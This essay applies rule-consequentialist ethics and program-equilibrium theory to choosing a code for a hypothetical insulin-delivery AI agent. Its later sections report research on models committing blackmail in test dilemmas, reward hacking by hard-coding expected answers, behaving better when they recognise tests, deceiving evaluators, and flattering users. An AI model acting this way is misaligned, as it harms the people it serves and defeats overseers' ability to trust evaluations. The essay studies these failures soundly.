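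Installation costs don't affect the choice on either of these tests, because both codes cost the same to install at the same acceptance rate. They matter on Smith's test because Code A needs expensive training to do well and Code B doesn't. A developer paying for the training should choose Code A only if it can get the model to 0.9 acceptance for less than 21 points per case, since 75 − 21 is 54.

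### Aiming at a rate and missing it

Smith's test also has a weakness when teachers can't be sure of reaching their target rate. Suppose a new training method reduces the deduction for reaching 0.9 to 15 points per case. Code A's peak is now 60, which beats Code B's 54. But if the training fails and the model stays at 0.7, the 15 points are still deducted and Code A is worth only 10. If success and failure are equally likely, Code A averages 35. Choosing it would make sense only if the training had at least an 88 per cent chance of working.

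According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and some other rule consequentialists judge a code by the expected value of *teaching* it to everyone. They accept that some pupils will learn slightly different rules, some will know the rules but lack the will to follow them, and a few will become sceptics. This approach avoids having to choose an acceptance rate in advance, because the rate is one of the predicted results of teaching the code.

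This test suits a developer better than the other three, because a developer can decide what training to give a model but finds out only afterwards how well it worked. The developer should list the combinations of code and training programme it could afford, estimate the range of p that each would produce, and choose the one with the best average result. Brandt's attention to the burden of teaching a code leads naturally to the same calculation.

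### What happens in the other cases

Smith eventually argues against all the versions, including her own. One of her two objections concerns conditional rules. The other is that nobody can say what a code would achieve at 60 per cent acceptance without knowing what the other 40 per cent would do.

Smith's example is a code that requires people to repay all their debts. Someone who rejects it might repay every debt except those whose repayment would leave him destitute, pay late when short of money, repay double as a point of honour, or kill his creditors. These rejecters would affect other people very differently, and she sees no principled way to decide which of them to assume.

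The assumption about what rejecters do can change which code scores higher. In one of her cases, each of two codes has one follower and one rejecter. If the rejecter acts out of self-interest, the first code scores 160 and the second 175, counting guilt and social disapproval. If the rejecter follows the prevailing morality instead, the first scores 80 and the second 70.

The insulin example makes the same sort of assumption. A model that misapplies Code A scores −150, as if every failure were a wrongful intervention. In some failures, the model might instead overlook the test report, which would lead to the same outcome as having no rule and score zero. If all of Code A's failures were like that, its break-even point with Code B would drop from 0.83 to 0.5. Code A would then be the right choice under Smith's test at a p of 0.7, where it would be worth 70. If half the failures were oversights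 and half were wrongful interventions, the break-even point would be about 0.74.

Smith thinks it is hopeless to try to answer the question about people empirically, especially for the distant future. The question is much easier to answer for a model, because the developer can give the model thousands of test reports, see what it does when it goes wrong, and replace the assumed −150 with an estimate. Unusual cases could still produce failures that the tests missed, so the estimate needs a margin for error.

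### Copies that fail together

A 90 per cent acceptance rate carries different risks for people and for copies of a model. Suppose ten wholesalers supply a region, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly cancelling its insulin deliveries on a given day. If ten people decide independently, the chance that at least half cancel on the same day is about 1 in 600. If ten copies of one model read the same misleading certificate, they may all cancel or all deliver, and the chance of a regional shortage is then 1 in 10. Both cases average one wrongful cancellation a day.

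In all three tests, a code's value depends only on the acceptance rate, so the tests don't account for this difference. A developer could correct for it by assigning greater damage to each mistaken intervention. If shared failures raised the average damage from −150 to −400, Code A would need a p of about 0.92 to match Code B. Code B would then have the higher value even at Hooker's 90 per cent.

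People who accept a moral code also help to restrain those who don't, by complaining, refusing to deal with cheats and calling the police. Codes are judged at less than 100 per cent acceptance partly to leave room for rules about these responses. Copies of a model are much less able to correct one another, because if one misreads a certificate, a second copy checking its work will probably misread it too. The developer would need a different model, or a pharmacist, to check the work.

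### Reform in stages

The developer doesn't have to choose one code for good. It could install Code B now, improve the model, and move to Code A once the model is reliable enough. Suppose again that p rises by five percentage points a year, but that the model now improves through practice in simulated warehouses, whichever code the real agents use. Leaving the cost of training aside, the yearly averages are:

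| Year | p | Code A throughout | Code B throughout | Code B, then Code A from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 25 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 62.5 | 57 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 75 | 58 | 75 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 87.5 | 59 | 87.5 |
| Total | | 337.5 | 339 | 390 |

Keeping either code for all six years gives almost the same total, and switching between them scores more than 50 points higher than either. Moral education is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that small children learn simpler and less demanding rules than older children do, and holds that rule consequentialists should judge the rules taught at the end. A developer can't judge only the final code, because its model handles real insulin from the first year.

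The plan depends on being able to switch codes without losing much. Suppose switching causes a one-off loss, measured in points per case over one year's deliveries. If the loss is more than 51 points, the staged plan does worse over the six years than keeping Code B, so starting with Code B blocks the move to Code A, even though Code A would be far better by the end. A longer horizon would justify a larger loss, but managers who expect to move on in two years may not use one.

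Switching could become harder in several ways. Wholesalers might hire staff to read the agent's reports and build their delivery schedules around the time this takes. Regulators might write "refuse and report" into a standard that every competitor then has to meet. Years of training the model never to intervene might teach it that intervening is wrong in general. Hooker's tie-breaker would make switching slightly harder still, since it favours the code closer to the existing one when two codes look equally good. The reason for it is that social changes regularly have unexpected consequences, which usually seem to be bad, and bigger changes leave more room for them.

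The developer could take a smaller step by adding a code between the two, under which the agent holds a suspicious delivery for an hour while a person looks at the report. Suppose that holding the delivery is worth 80 when the agent is right and −20 when it is wrong. This code would then be the best of the three when p is between 0.75 and about 0.87. Using it in years 3 and 4 would raise the six-year total from 390 to 396.5, so the extra step is worth taking only if it adds less than 6.5 points to the loss from switching. In other cases, a halfway code could be worse than either of the codes it falls between, as the economic theory of second best implies.

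The developer also has to carry out the move to Code A in year 4, and it may not do so. An actualist would ask whether the developer would in fact switch. If it wouldn't, the plan is worth no more than Code B throughout, and the developer should compare that with the alternatives. A securitist would ask what the developer could do today to make the switch more likely or easier. It could publish the level of p at which it will review the code, write the possibility of a change into its contracts, and tell the model and its customers that Code B reflects the model's present reliability and is not a permanent view about intervention.

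Setting that level right at the break-even point would be a mistake. If the company switches when it measures p at 0.85, it gains 5.5 points per case if the measurement is right. If the true figure is 0.75, it loses 17.5. So the switch is worth making only if the company is more than about 76 per cent sure that the higher figure is correct. Switching too early could also make Code A unavailable for longer than waiting would have, because a wholesaler that has seen an agent cancel good insulin may never again let one handle its deliveries.

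## Codes that set different rules for different levels of compliance

A conditional code, whose rules depend on how many others comply, could in principle be the best code at every level of compliance. A developer would then not have to choose between the ideal code and the realistic one. However, this would only help with failures by other people and systems, not with the model's own errors. For example, a model that misreads test reports may also misread a rule about when to distrust its own reading.

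Reciprocity is a familiar conditional rule. Schmidtz (2024), in *Toward Moral Science*, describes a way to rebuild duty-based ethics around it, though he does not adopt the resulting theory himself. On this theory, people should ask which *strategy* everyone could adopt, rather than which behaviour, because others may respond to unconditional cooperation by free-riding. The strategy it recommends is to reciprocate.

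### Coarse rules and fine ones

Michael Ridge, who judges codes by their average value over all acceptance rates, thinks the best code would contain several conditional rules. Hooker and Fletcher quote his suggestions, which include rules for when virtually everyone accepts the code, when most people do, when at least a majority do and when virtually nobody does. A code could even give separate instructions for 99 per cent acceptance, 98 per cent and so on. People who followed it would probably do more good, but every new generation would have to learn and remember about a hundred sets of instructions. Ridge accepts that a few coarse rules could be better because of this burden.

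An AI model could easily store a hundred sets of instructions, one for each level of compliance. But adding levels would still make the code harder to install, because the developer would have to test the model at each level and the agent would have to find out which one applied. Suppose the agent's estimate of other people's compliance can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. If the rules change only at 50 per cent, the error matters only when the true figure is between 40 and 60 per cent. If they change at every percentage point, the agent will nearly always choose the wrong rule, although neighbouring rules may be so similar that this does little harm.

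Brad Hooker wants fewer conditions. According to Hooker and Fletcher, his code mentions other people's compliance only to discourage free-riding. Nobody has to show kindness or self-denying restraint towards people who refuse to return them. Smith thinks Hooker needs a broader rule, under which you ought not to contribute to a public good if doing so is burdensome and too few others are contributing for your contribution to secure it. Under a rule like this, an agent would stop attaching coded safety labels to its messages if hardly any other system could read them.

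Low compliance does not always reduce what a person should do. Hooker and Fletcher expect Ridge's theory to require more help for the poor as fewer people accept good rules, up to enormous sacrifices when almost nobody else does. They reject this requirement as too demanding, but it shows that a conditional code can't rely on the acceptance rate alone. The rules must also depend on what one more contribution would do, since a lone donor can still save a life but a lone label-writer achieves nothing.

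### Three factories on a river

Smith bases her objection to conditional rules on an example in which three factories stand on a river. Each can discharge its waste into the water or burn it, which costs more. The river stays healthy if at most one factory discharges. The owners cannot make an agreement, and their code has three rules:

- If both other factories are discharging, discharge your waste.
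- If exactly one other factory is discharging, burn your waste.
- If neither of the others is discharging, discharge your waste.

Each rule tells an owner to do whatever is best given what the others are doing. To see the problem, suppose that a polluted river scores −100 and that each factory burning its waste subtracts 10. (These numbers are invented.)

| Factories discharging | River | Total | Owners obeying the code |
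|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Polluted | −100 | All three |
| 2 | Polluted | −110 | None |
| 1 | Healthy | −20 | All three |
| 0 | Healthy | −30 | None |

When all three discharge, each owner sees two others discharging, so each obeys the first rule. When one discharges and two burn, the discharger obeys the third rule and the burners obey the second. Everyone complies in both cases, so full compliance is worth −100 if the river is polluted, as in the first case, or −20 if it is healthy, as in the second. A simple code that told everyone to burn would be worth −30, which is between these values, so we can't say whether the conditional code is better or worse.

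Smith leaves open whether there is no fact about what would happen under full compliance or there is one that people can't discover. If there is a fact, a developer could work with probabilities. The conditional code would then be better than the simple one if the chance of a healthy river were above 87.5 per cent.

The problem remains when some people reject the code. If 90 per cent of the owners on a hundred such rivers accept it, and those owners are scattered at random, about 73 rivers will have three owners who all accept it. Each of those rivers could end up healthy or polluted. Replacing the three rules with "do the most good you can in your circumstances" would not help, because that rule requires the same acts.

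Richard Brandt would have objected to the third rule because he thought people too easily convince themselves that enough others are already contributing. But if the code tells owners to burn in that situation, all three comply if they all burn and also if they all discharge, so the value of full compliance is still indeterminate.

Changing the first rule works better. Suppose owners must burn whenever *any* other factory is discharging, and may discharge only if none is. Then they all comply only when exactly one discharges, and full compliance is worth −20. The drawback is that an owner with two neighbours who will always discharge loses 10 points by burning her waste to no benefit. The original rule exempts her from this, but the same exemption allows three willing owners to pollute the river together. A developer might well accept the occasional loss of 10 points to avoid losing 80.

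Smith's other objection, that we may not know what people who reject the code would do, makes the indeterminacy harder to deal with, because whether the code has a definite value can depend on what they do. Suppose two owners accept her original three rules and one rejects them. If the rejecter always burns his waste, the other two both comply only when one of them discharges, so the code has a definite value of −20. If he always discharges, they both comply when they both burn, for a total of −20, and also when they both discharge, for a total of −100, so the code has no definite value.

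Assumptions about rejecters don't always change which code ranks higher. In one of Smith's cases, the same code scores 20 points higher than the other whether the rejecter acts from self-interest or follows the prevailing morality. A developer could at least check whether its preferred code still ranks higher under several assumptions about what rejecters do.

### Looking for willing partners

When all three owners follow the code and discharge, none of them is refusing to cooperate, since each would burn if exactly one of the others did. The rules fail because they depend on what the other owners are doing, not on what those owners are willing to do.

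In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) develops a theory in which agents look for others who are willing to cooperate. He starts with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth nothing. The rule "push if and only if the other pushes" has the same defect as the factory rules, since both people obey it when they both push and also when neither does.

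Other rules lead to a definite result but raise a different problem. Full compliance is worth 10 if both people must push whatever happens, and also if Poof must always push and Whiff must push only if Poof does. Someone who tests codes by full compliance can't choose between these two, even though they give Whiff opposite instructions when Poof fails to push. Rule consequentialists who assume 90 per cent acceptance can partly answer this point, because they count what happens when some people fail, but they still face the indeterminacy.

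Regan thinks that people want two things from a consequentialist theory. Each person who follows it should do the most good she can in her circumstances, and a group whose members all follow it should do the most good they can together. He offers a proof that no theory can guarantee both if it only specifies which acts to do. It must also specify how to decide. His own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, tells each person to:

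1. Be ready to do her part in the best joint plan.
2. Identify the others who are willing and well informed, and who correctly identify their partners in turn.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving or is disposed to behave.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour.
5. Do her part in it.

If nobody else is willing, she simply does the most good she can alone. Regan's procedure can be applied to the factories as follows.

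| Willing owners | What the others do | Best joint plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | – | One discharges, two burn | −20 |
| Two | Discharge | Both burn | −20 |
| Two | Burn | One discharges, one burns | −20 |
| One | Both discharge | Discharge | −100 |

This rules out cases where everyone follows the theory but the group still misses the best joint outcome. If three willing owners all discharge, they have not carried out the best joint plan, so they have not followed the theory. An owner whose two neighbours will not cooperate also avoids a useless sacrifice, as Hooker and Ridge wanted.

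However, when all three are willing, there are three equally good plans, one for each factory that might discharge. Regan suggests several ways to break such ties. People can look for a cue that stands out to everyone. For example, if two people must each write "heads" or "tails" and try to match without talking, most will write "heads". Precedent can also be a cue, so the owners could let whichever factory discharged last time do so again. If there is no cue, they can settle for a slightly worse plan that everyone can identify, such as all burning their waste, which scores −30, only 10 points below the best result.

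They could also choose at random. In the factory case, the best result comes from each owner discharging about one time in 20, which gives an average of −29.2. That is hardly better than always burning, so the owners would benefit from finding a cue.

Regan admits that few people could carry out his full procedure in a complicated case, because each has to check other people's beliefs about one another. In practice, he would have them make a reasonable estimate of how many people of each relevant kind are willing to cooperate, and act on it. They need not know which individuals are willing. A developer could estimate these numbers from records of how pharmacies had responded to earlier warnings.

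### Copies that share a code

Now suppose three copies of one AI model run the factories. They can find willing partners more easily than human owners can, because each can expect the others to have the same code. But they have to know that they are dealing with copies, and that the factories' owners have not given them conflicting instructions.

Copies may find it harder to choose who discharges, because they will all pick the same option if they have the same information and reason in the same way. Without randomising, the best they can do is for all of them to burn, for a total of −30. Giving each copy a number and letting number 1 discharge would raise the total to −20.

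The timing of their decisions matters too. Suppose the copies follow Smith's three rules and all start by burning. If they check the river at the same moment, each sees that no other factory is discharging, and all three start to discharge. At the next check, each sees two others discharging and carries on, so the river stays polluted although every copy obeys its code. If they check in turn, the first switches to discharging, and the other two see this and keep burning. Similarly, if three wholesalers' agents each held back a suspect insulin delivery whenever no other agent was doing so, they might all hold back deliveries on the same morning and leave a region short. The developer could prevent this by making the agents check in a fixed order.

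### Programs that read one another

Some programs can base their actions on one another's instructions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In one example, two people decide whether to let each other use their disk space. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space without sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested players normally refuse to cooperate.

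Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, don't". The texts match, so both share. If one player submits anything else, the other's program doesn't share, and the player who changed programs ends up worse off, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a *program equilibrium*.

Identical programs can act differently, because Tennenholtz allows each to look up its player's number. Three factories could run the same program, with factory 1 discharging and the others burning. That would settle both which factories are willing and what each one does.

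But Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if all the others tried to minimize her payoff. Many of these outcomes are bad. For example, two programs that never share are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's programs does not lead players to choose a good code.

A test for identical text is also fragile, as Oesterheld points out in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). If two developers wrote the same rule in slightly different words, their programs would fail the test. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that avoid this problem by reasoning about what the other program will do. The simplest searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

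A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. They also never cooperate with a program that defects.

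Oesterheld uses simulation instead of proof. If two programs always had to simulate each other before acting, neither would ever finish, so his program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs interact, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last step is always a decision to cooperate, which each earlier step copies. If the other program always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only 5 per cent of the time.

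Two people can obey the rule "cooperate if and only if the other does" by both cooperating or by both refusing, so the rule does not determine which they will do if it covers only their acts. These programs avoid that problem because a program also needs a procedure for reaching its decision, and in these cases the procedure leads to cooperation. Regan had similarly concluded that a theory must specify how to decide.

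*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that programs of this general type can sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original. But they cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless they share a source of randomness, such as a random number that they can all read. A shared random number could also help the factories by determining whose turn it is to discharge.

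These results would be hard to apply directly to AI agents built on language models, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a rule about sharing disk space. Simulation looks more practical, since one agent could run a copy of another and see how it responds. The other agent's developer would have to allow this, and the copy would have to behave in the simulation as the original does in real use. Pharmacists and warehouse managers have no source code to inspect, so an insulin agent would still have to judge them by their conduct.

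### Mistakes and deception

In Tennenholtz's games, the computer that lets the programs read one another also runs them, so a player cannot show one program and run another. Outside such games, a company could publish a cooperative code and deploy an agent with private instructions to ignore it. Even honest partners can misjudge each other. Regan notes that cooperation fails if Whiff is willing to push but Poof wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish.

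In the factory case, an owner should burn unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that her choice will make no difference to the river. Her choice affects the river only if exactly one other factory discharges. Burning then keeps the river healthy and gains 90 points over discharging. If both of the others discharge or neither does, burning loses 10 points.

An owner who relied on her best guess could do much worse. Suppose it is her turn to discharge under the joint plan, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the others is secretly discharging. Her best guess would be that both are burning, and she would probably be right, but discharging would score −38 on average, while burning would score −28. A developer could allow for this in the code by telling the agent to contribute unless it has strong evidence that its contribution would be useless, which would be nearly as simple as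 an unconditional rule.

Conditional rules also give other people a reason to misrepresent what they will do. If two owners will burn whenever the third is certain to discharge, the third can save money by announcing that he will never burn. Regan's theory takes account of how non-cooperators would respond to pressure, so the willing owners could refuse to burn if that would change the third owner's mind. Otherwise, they should burn and let him benefit. Programs like Tennenholtz's deter this behaviour by punishing anyone who departs from the shared code, but in the factory case the punishment would be to pollute the river, which would harm everyone who lives beside it.

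A developer could reduce the risk of deception by measuring how others behave itself, rather than leaving each agent to judge. For example, it could measure every month how many pharmacies act on automated warnings, then tell all copies of the insulin agent which rule to follow. One false message could then no longer persuade an agent that the pharmacies had stopped responding. But if the developer's measurement were wrong, every copy would follow the wrong rule until the next measurement.

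## How reliably trained models follow their codes

For the insulin agent, Code A (intervene) is better than Code B (refuse and report) only if p, the share of cases in which the agent applies its code as intended, is above about 0.83. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have published measurements of how often real models follow their codes, with some rates above 0.83 and some below. None of these tests involved a case like the insulin one, so their relevance to p depends on what the researchers asked the models to do and how they graded the answers.

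### Scores against published specifications

OpenAI has tested its models against its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the document. In one of them, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user then asks for three. Only a reply with one haiku complies. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores the reply from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and a note on what compliance requires. It scores each reply five times, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

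| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better than GPT-4o, though partly because OpenAI changed the document after training the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking has the highest score, but it was also the grader, and it may give higher scores to replies like its own. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is also small. Even if the 596 conversations were a random sample of real ones, a score of 87 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

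Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight clauses by their importance or by how often they matter in practice. A model loses as many points for writing three haikus as for mishandling an emergency. The conversations are also simple, everyday text exchanges with no hostile users and no agents at work, so an insulin wholesaler can learn little from them about its own software.

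*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against 118 statements from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all. The main test checks a minimal requirement, that a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document when that same model is the judge. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6 per cent of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9 per cent and Google's in 64 per cent.

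The Google figure may be weak evidence of how well training works, because Google DeepMind may never have tried to train its models to follow the rules they were tested on. The rules are a 2022 list for an earlier system called Sparrow, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

Ahmed and colleagues also chose their prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant replies, so their rates do not estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use. And 20 prompts are too few to judge compliance with a single rule. If a model passes 16 of them, its true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. Code A would be worse than having no rule at 58 per cent, and clearly better than Code B at 92 per cent.

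### When a code has more than one reading

To measure a compliance rate, people must be able to tell whether a model has complied. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where people can't tell. The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. A model can't fully follow the manager's instructions and also protect the business from a bad decision.

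Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. At least two models gave significantly different answers on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed with one another on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three judges from different developers.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
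|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When the five models give very different replies that all fail, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the document is at fault, since one of the replies should have been acceptable. They read such cases and found principles that contradict each other, so no amount of training will make a model comply with both.

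The judges also disagreed often, with any two of them giving the same verdict only about 70 per cent of the time. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of cases if a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4 per cent if one objection to the same replies was enough.

Errors in marking can move a developer from one side of the threshold to the other. Let s be the share of compliant replies that a grader passes, and f the share of non-compliant replies that it passes by mistake. The measured score m is then sp + f(1 − p), which gives:

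p = (m − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the insulin agent scores 80 per cent. If the grader passes 90 per cent of good replies and 20 per cent of bad ones, the true p is about 0.86, and Code A is the better choice. If a more lenient grader passes 98 per cent of good replies and 30 per cent of bad ones, p is about 0.74, and Code B is better. The developer could estimate s and f by having pharmacists mark a sample of the replies.

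Sometimes a model does better by breaking a rule than by following it. One clause that Ahmed and colleagues tested requires models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. In one emergency, the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Training the models to follow this clause would have raised their scores but made them less useful to someone in danger. The insulin arithmetic is based on the assumptions that the code is worth following and that every departure from Code A does harm, so it leaves out this possibility.

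It is easier to check whether the agent followed Code B than Code A. The wholesaler's records show whether the agent refused to book the lorry and sent its report to the right person. Only someone who understands test certificates can judge whether it was right to cancel a delivery, and two such people may disagree. Chan similarly contrasts banning certain content, which is fairly easy to check, with balancing two principles. He also fears that developers under pressure to publish high scores will write vaguer codes, or leave out rules that they expect their models to break. Such a developer would adopt a simpler code because of how outsiders score it, which is a poor reason if the harder code would be better for patients.

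### Training on reasons as well as rules

Training can change these rates considerably, and the kind of training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve a strong goal through serious wrongdoing, such as blackmail. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong in an average of 22 per cent of runs across three such tests.

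The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then used responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. The best version of these lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 per cent.

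A different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. These examples were quite unlike the tests because a *user* faced the dilemma, and the model only had to give advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

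Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to teach a model why some actions are better than others. Their evidence is good, but it doesn't isolate the effect of teaching reasons. A model rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of wrongdoing was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways besides giving them better reasons.

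Better training material could also lower the cost of installing Code A, perhaps to below the 21 points per case that the developer can afford to spend on raising p from 0.7 to 0.9.

The same work gives a reason to doubt high test scores when a model has trained on similar material. Anthropic trained one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Similarly, if a developer trained its insulin agent on the same documents it later used for testing, the agent's measured p could rise while its p in real warehouses hardly changed.

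These tests also measure restraint. An agent passes by not committing blackmail or sabotage, so one that never did anything would always pass. Code A requires the agent to take drastic action in the right cases and only in those. The fall from 22 to 3 per cent is therefore better evidence that training can make a model follow Code B than that it can make a model good at following Code A. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Wholesalers often give software their own brand names, so a developer should check that renaming its agent doesn't change how it behaves.

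### Tests that models recognise

A model may follow its code more closely when something in the situation suggests a test. Suppose the insulin agent scores 90 per cent overall, recognises half of the cases as tests, and applies its code correctly in 98 per cent of those. It was then right in only 82 per cent of the others. If nothing in a real warehouse looks like a test, the better estimate of its reliability there is 0.82, which is just below Code A's threshold.

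Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its work on searching for failures in models, and advises caution about the frequencies it reports. Its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often adapted the scenarios to particular models, which would tend to make failures look more common than they are. Failures tend to look rarer than they are when models recognize that they are being tested. A developer who doesn't know the size of either effect can't assume that they cancel out.

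It is hard to measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as o3, averaged over 24 test environments. GPT-5 also deceived less often in runs where it remarked that it might be in a test, but this pattern came from differences between the environments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore withdrew its earlier suggestion that GPT-5 was honest because it thought it might be in a test.

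An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In one environment, GPT-5 mentions a test in 80 of 100 runs and deceives in 5 per cent of runs. In another, it mentions a test in 20 of 100 runs and deceives in 25 per cent. Within each environment, it deceives at the same rate whether or not it mentions a test. But across all 200 runs, it deceives in 9 per cent of those where it mentions a test and 21 per cent of those where it doesn't, so mentioning a test seems to more than halve the rate of deception.

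So this evidence no longer strongly supports the worry, but the worry remains, since a model could recognise a test without saying so. A more direct experiment would use a single scenario and add or remove the details that make it look artificial.

Developers can also test models on material from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI ran a pilot that estimated rates of safety-relevant behaviour on conversations broadly like those of its recent users, with identifying details removed. Such prompts give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they are most useful for common situations. A warehouse agent might handle orders for months before finding a document about failed insulin, so a random sample of its work would contain hardly any such cases.

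### Forbidding what training rewards

Some training teaches a model to break its rules. Developers often train models to write software by rewarding programs that pass a set of checks. A model can learn to pass the checks without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program, which is called *reward hacking*. If the instructions forbid this and the checks miss it, training rewards the model for disobeying. The developer can try to improve the checks. If that fails, it can use *inoculation prompting*, which means changing the instructions during training to permit or even request reward hacking, then returning to the normal instructions afterward.

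In *Inoculation Prompting*, a paper with co-authors at Anthropic, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for a bad habit during training makes a model less likely to show it later. They trained fairly small models on examples that combined the habit with a useful skill. In the first experiment, every example was a program that passed the one visible check by cheating. A model trained on these with ordinary instructions learned to cheat. When the training instructions asked for a program that would work only on the visible check, the model cheated less in later use and solved more problems correctly. The method also reduced flattery of users whose calculations were wrong, abusive replies in online debates, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

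Probably, a model trained on the plain examples learns to cheat when someone asks for a program, while one trained on the altered examples learns to cheat when someone asks it to cheat. Consistent with this, irrelevant instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much less well. Requests that had made a model misbehave more before training also generally protected it better afterwards.

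Wichers and colleagues compared a request to cheat, rather than a permission, with ordinary instructions that didn't mention cheating. Their results therefore don't quite show that a rule which a model breaks during training generalises worse than a permission. To measure the effect of a prohibition, they would have had to train another model on the same examples with an instruction not to cheat. That model would probably have turned out no better than the one with ordinary instructions, since it would have learned to cheat even when told not to, but this is an inference from their results. They also trained their models only by imitation, whereas reward hacking usually develops through trial and error.

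Even if the inference is right, it is about how to teach a code rather than which code to install. The permission applies only during training, and the developer still wants a model that doesn't cheat. Suppose the insulin agent's Code A says "cancel a delivery only after looking for a retest", but the simulated training warehouses reward every cancellation that follows a failed test. The agent then gets the same reward whether or not it looks for a retest, and learns that this part of its code doesn't matter. The developer should correct the scoring. If it can't, it could tell the agent that retests don't count in this exercise, or train it on a simpler code that the scoring can enforce. In this case, a stricter rule could do worse than a looser one because training didn't enforce it.

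The method is also fragile. In the flattery experiment, changing "behave as if the above solution is correct" to "respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to. Early results also suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on.

Earlier research had shown that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing programs with security flaws, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies, including inoculation prompting. With each remedy, the models did well on the standard questions but misbehaved when a question resembled the training material.

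One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. When 20 per cent of the examples contained flawed programs, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer like program code, the rate was 22.3 per cent, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2 per cent. Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour could still leave the problem in place. After inoculation prompting, the bad behaviour returned when the instructions looked like those used in training, even if they had the opposite meaning. A developer that permitted a behaviour in training and later added a warning against it could therefore trigger that behaviour.

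Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting because Anthropic has used it to train its production models. The side effect was smaller, though still present, when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so its models may be less affected than the ones in these experiments.

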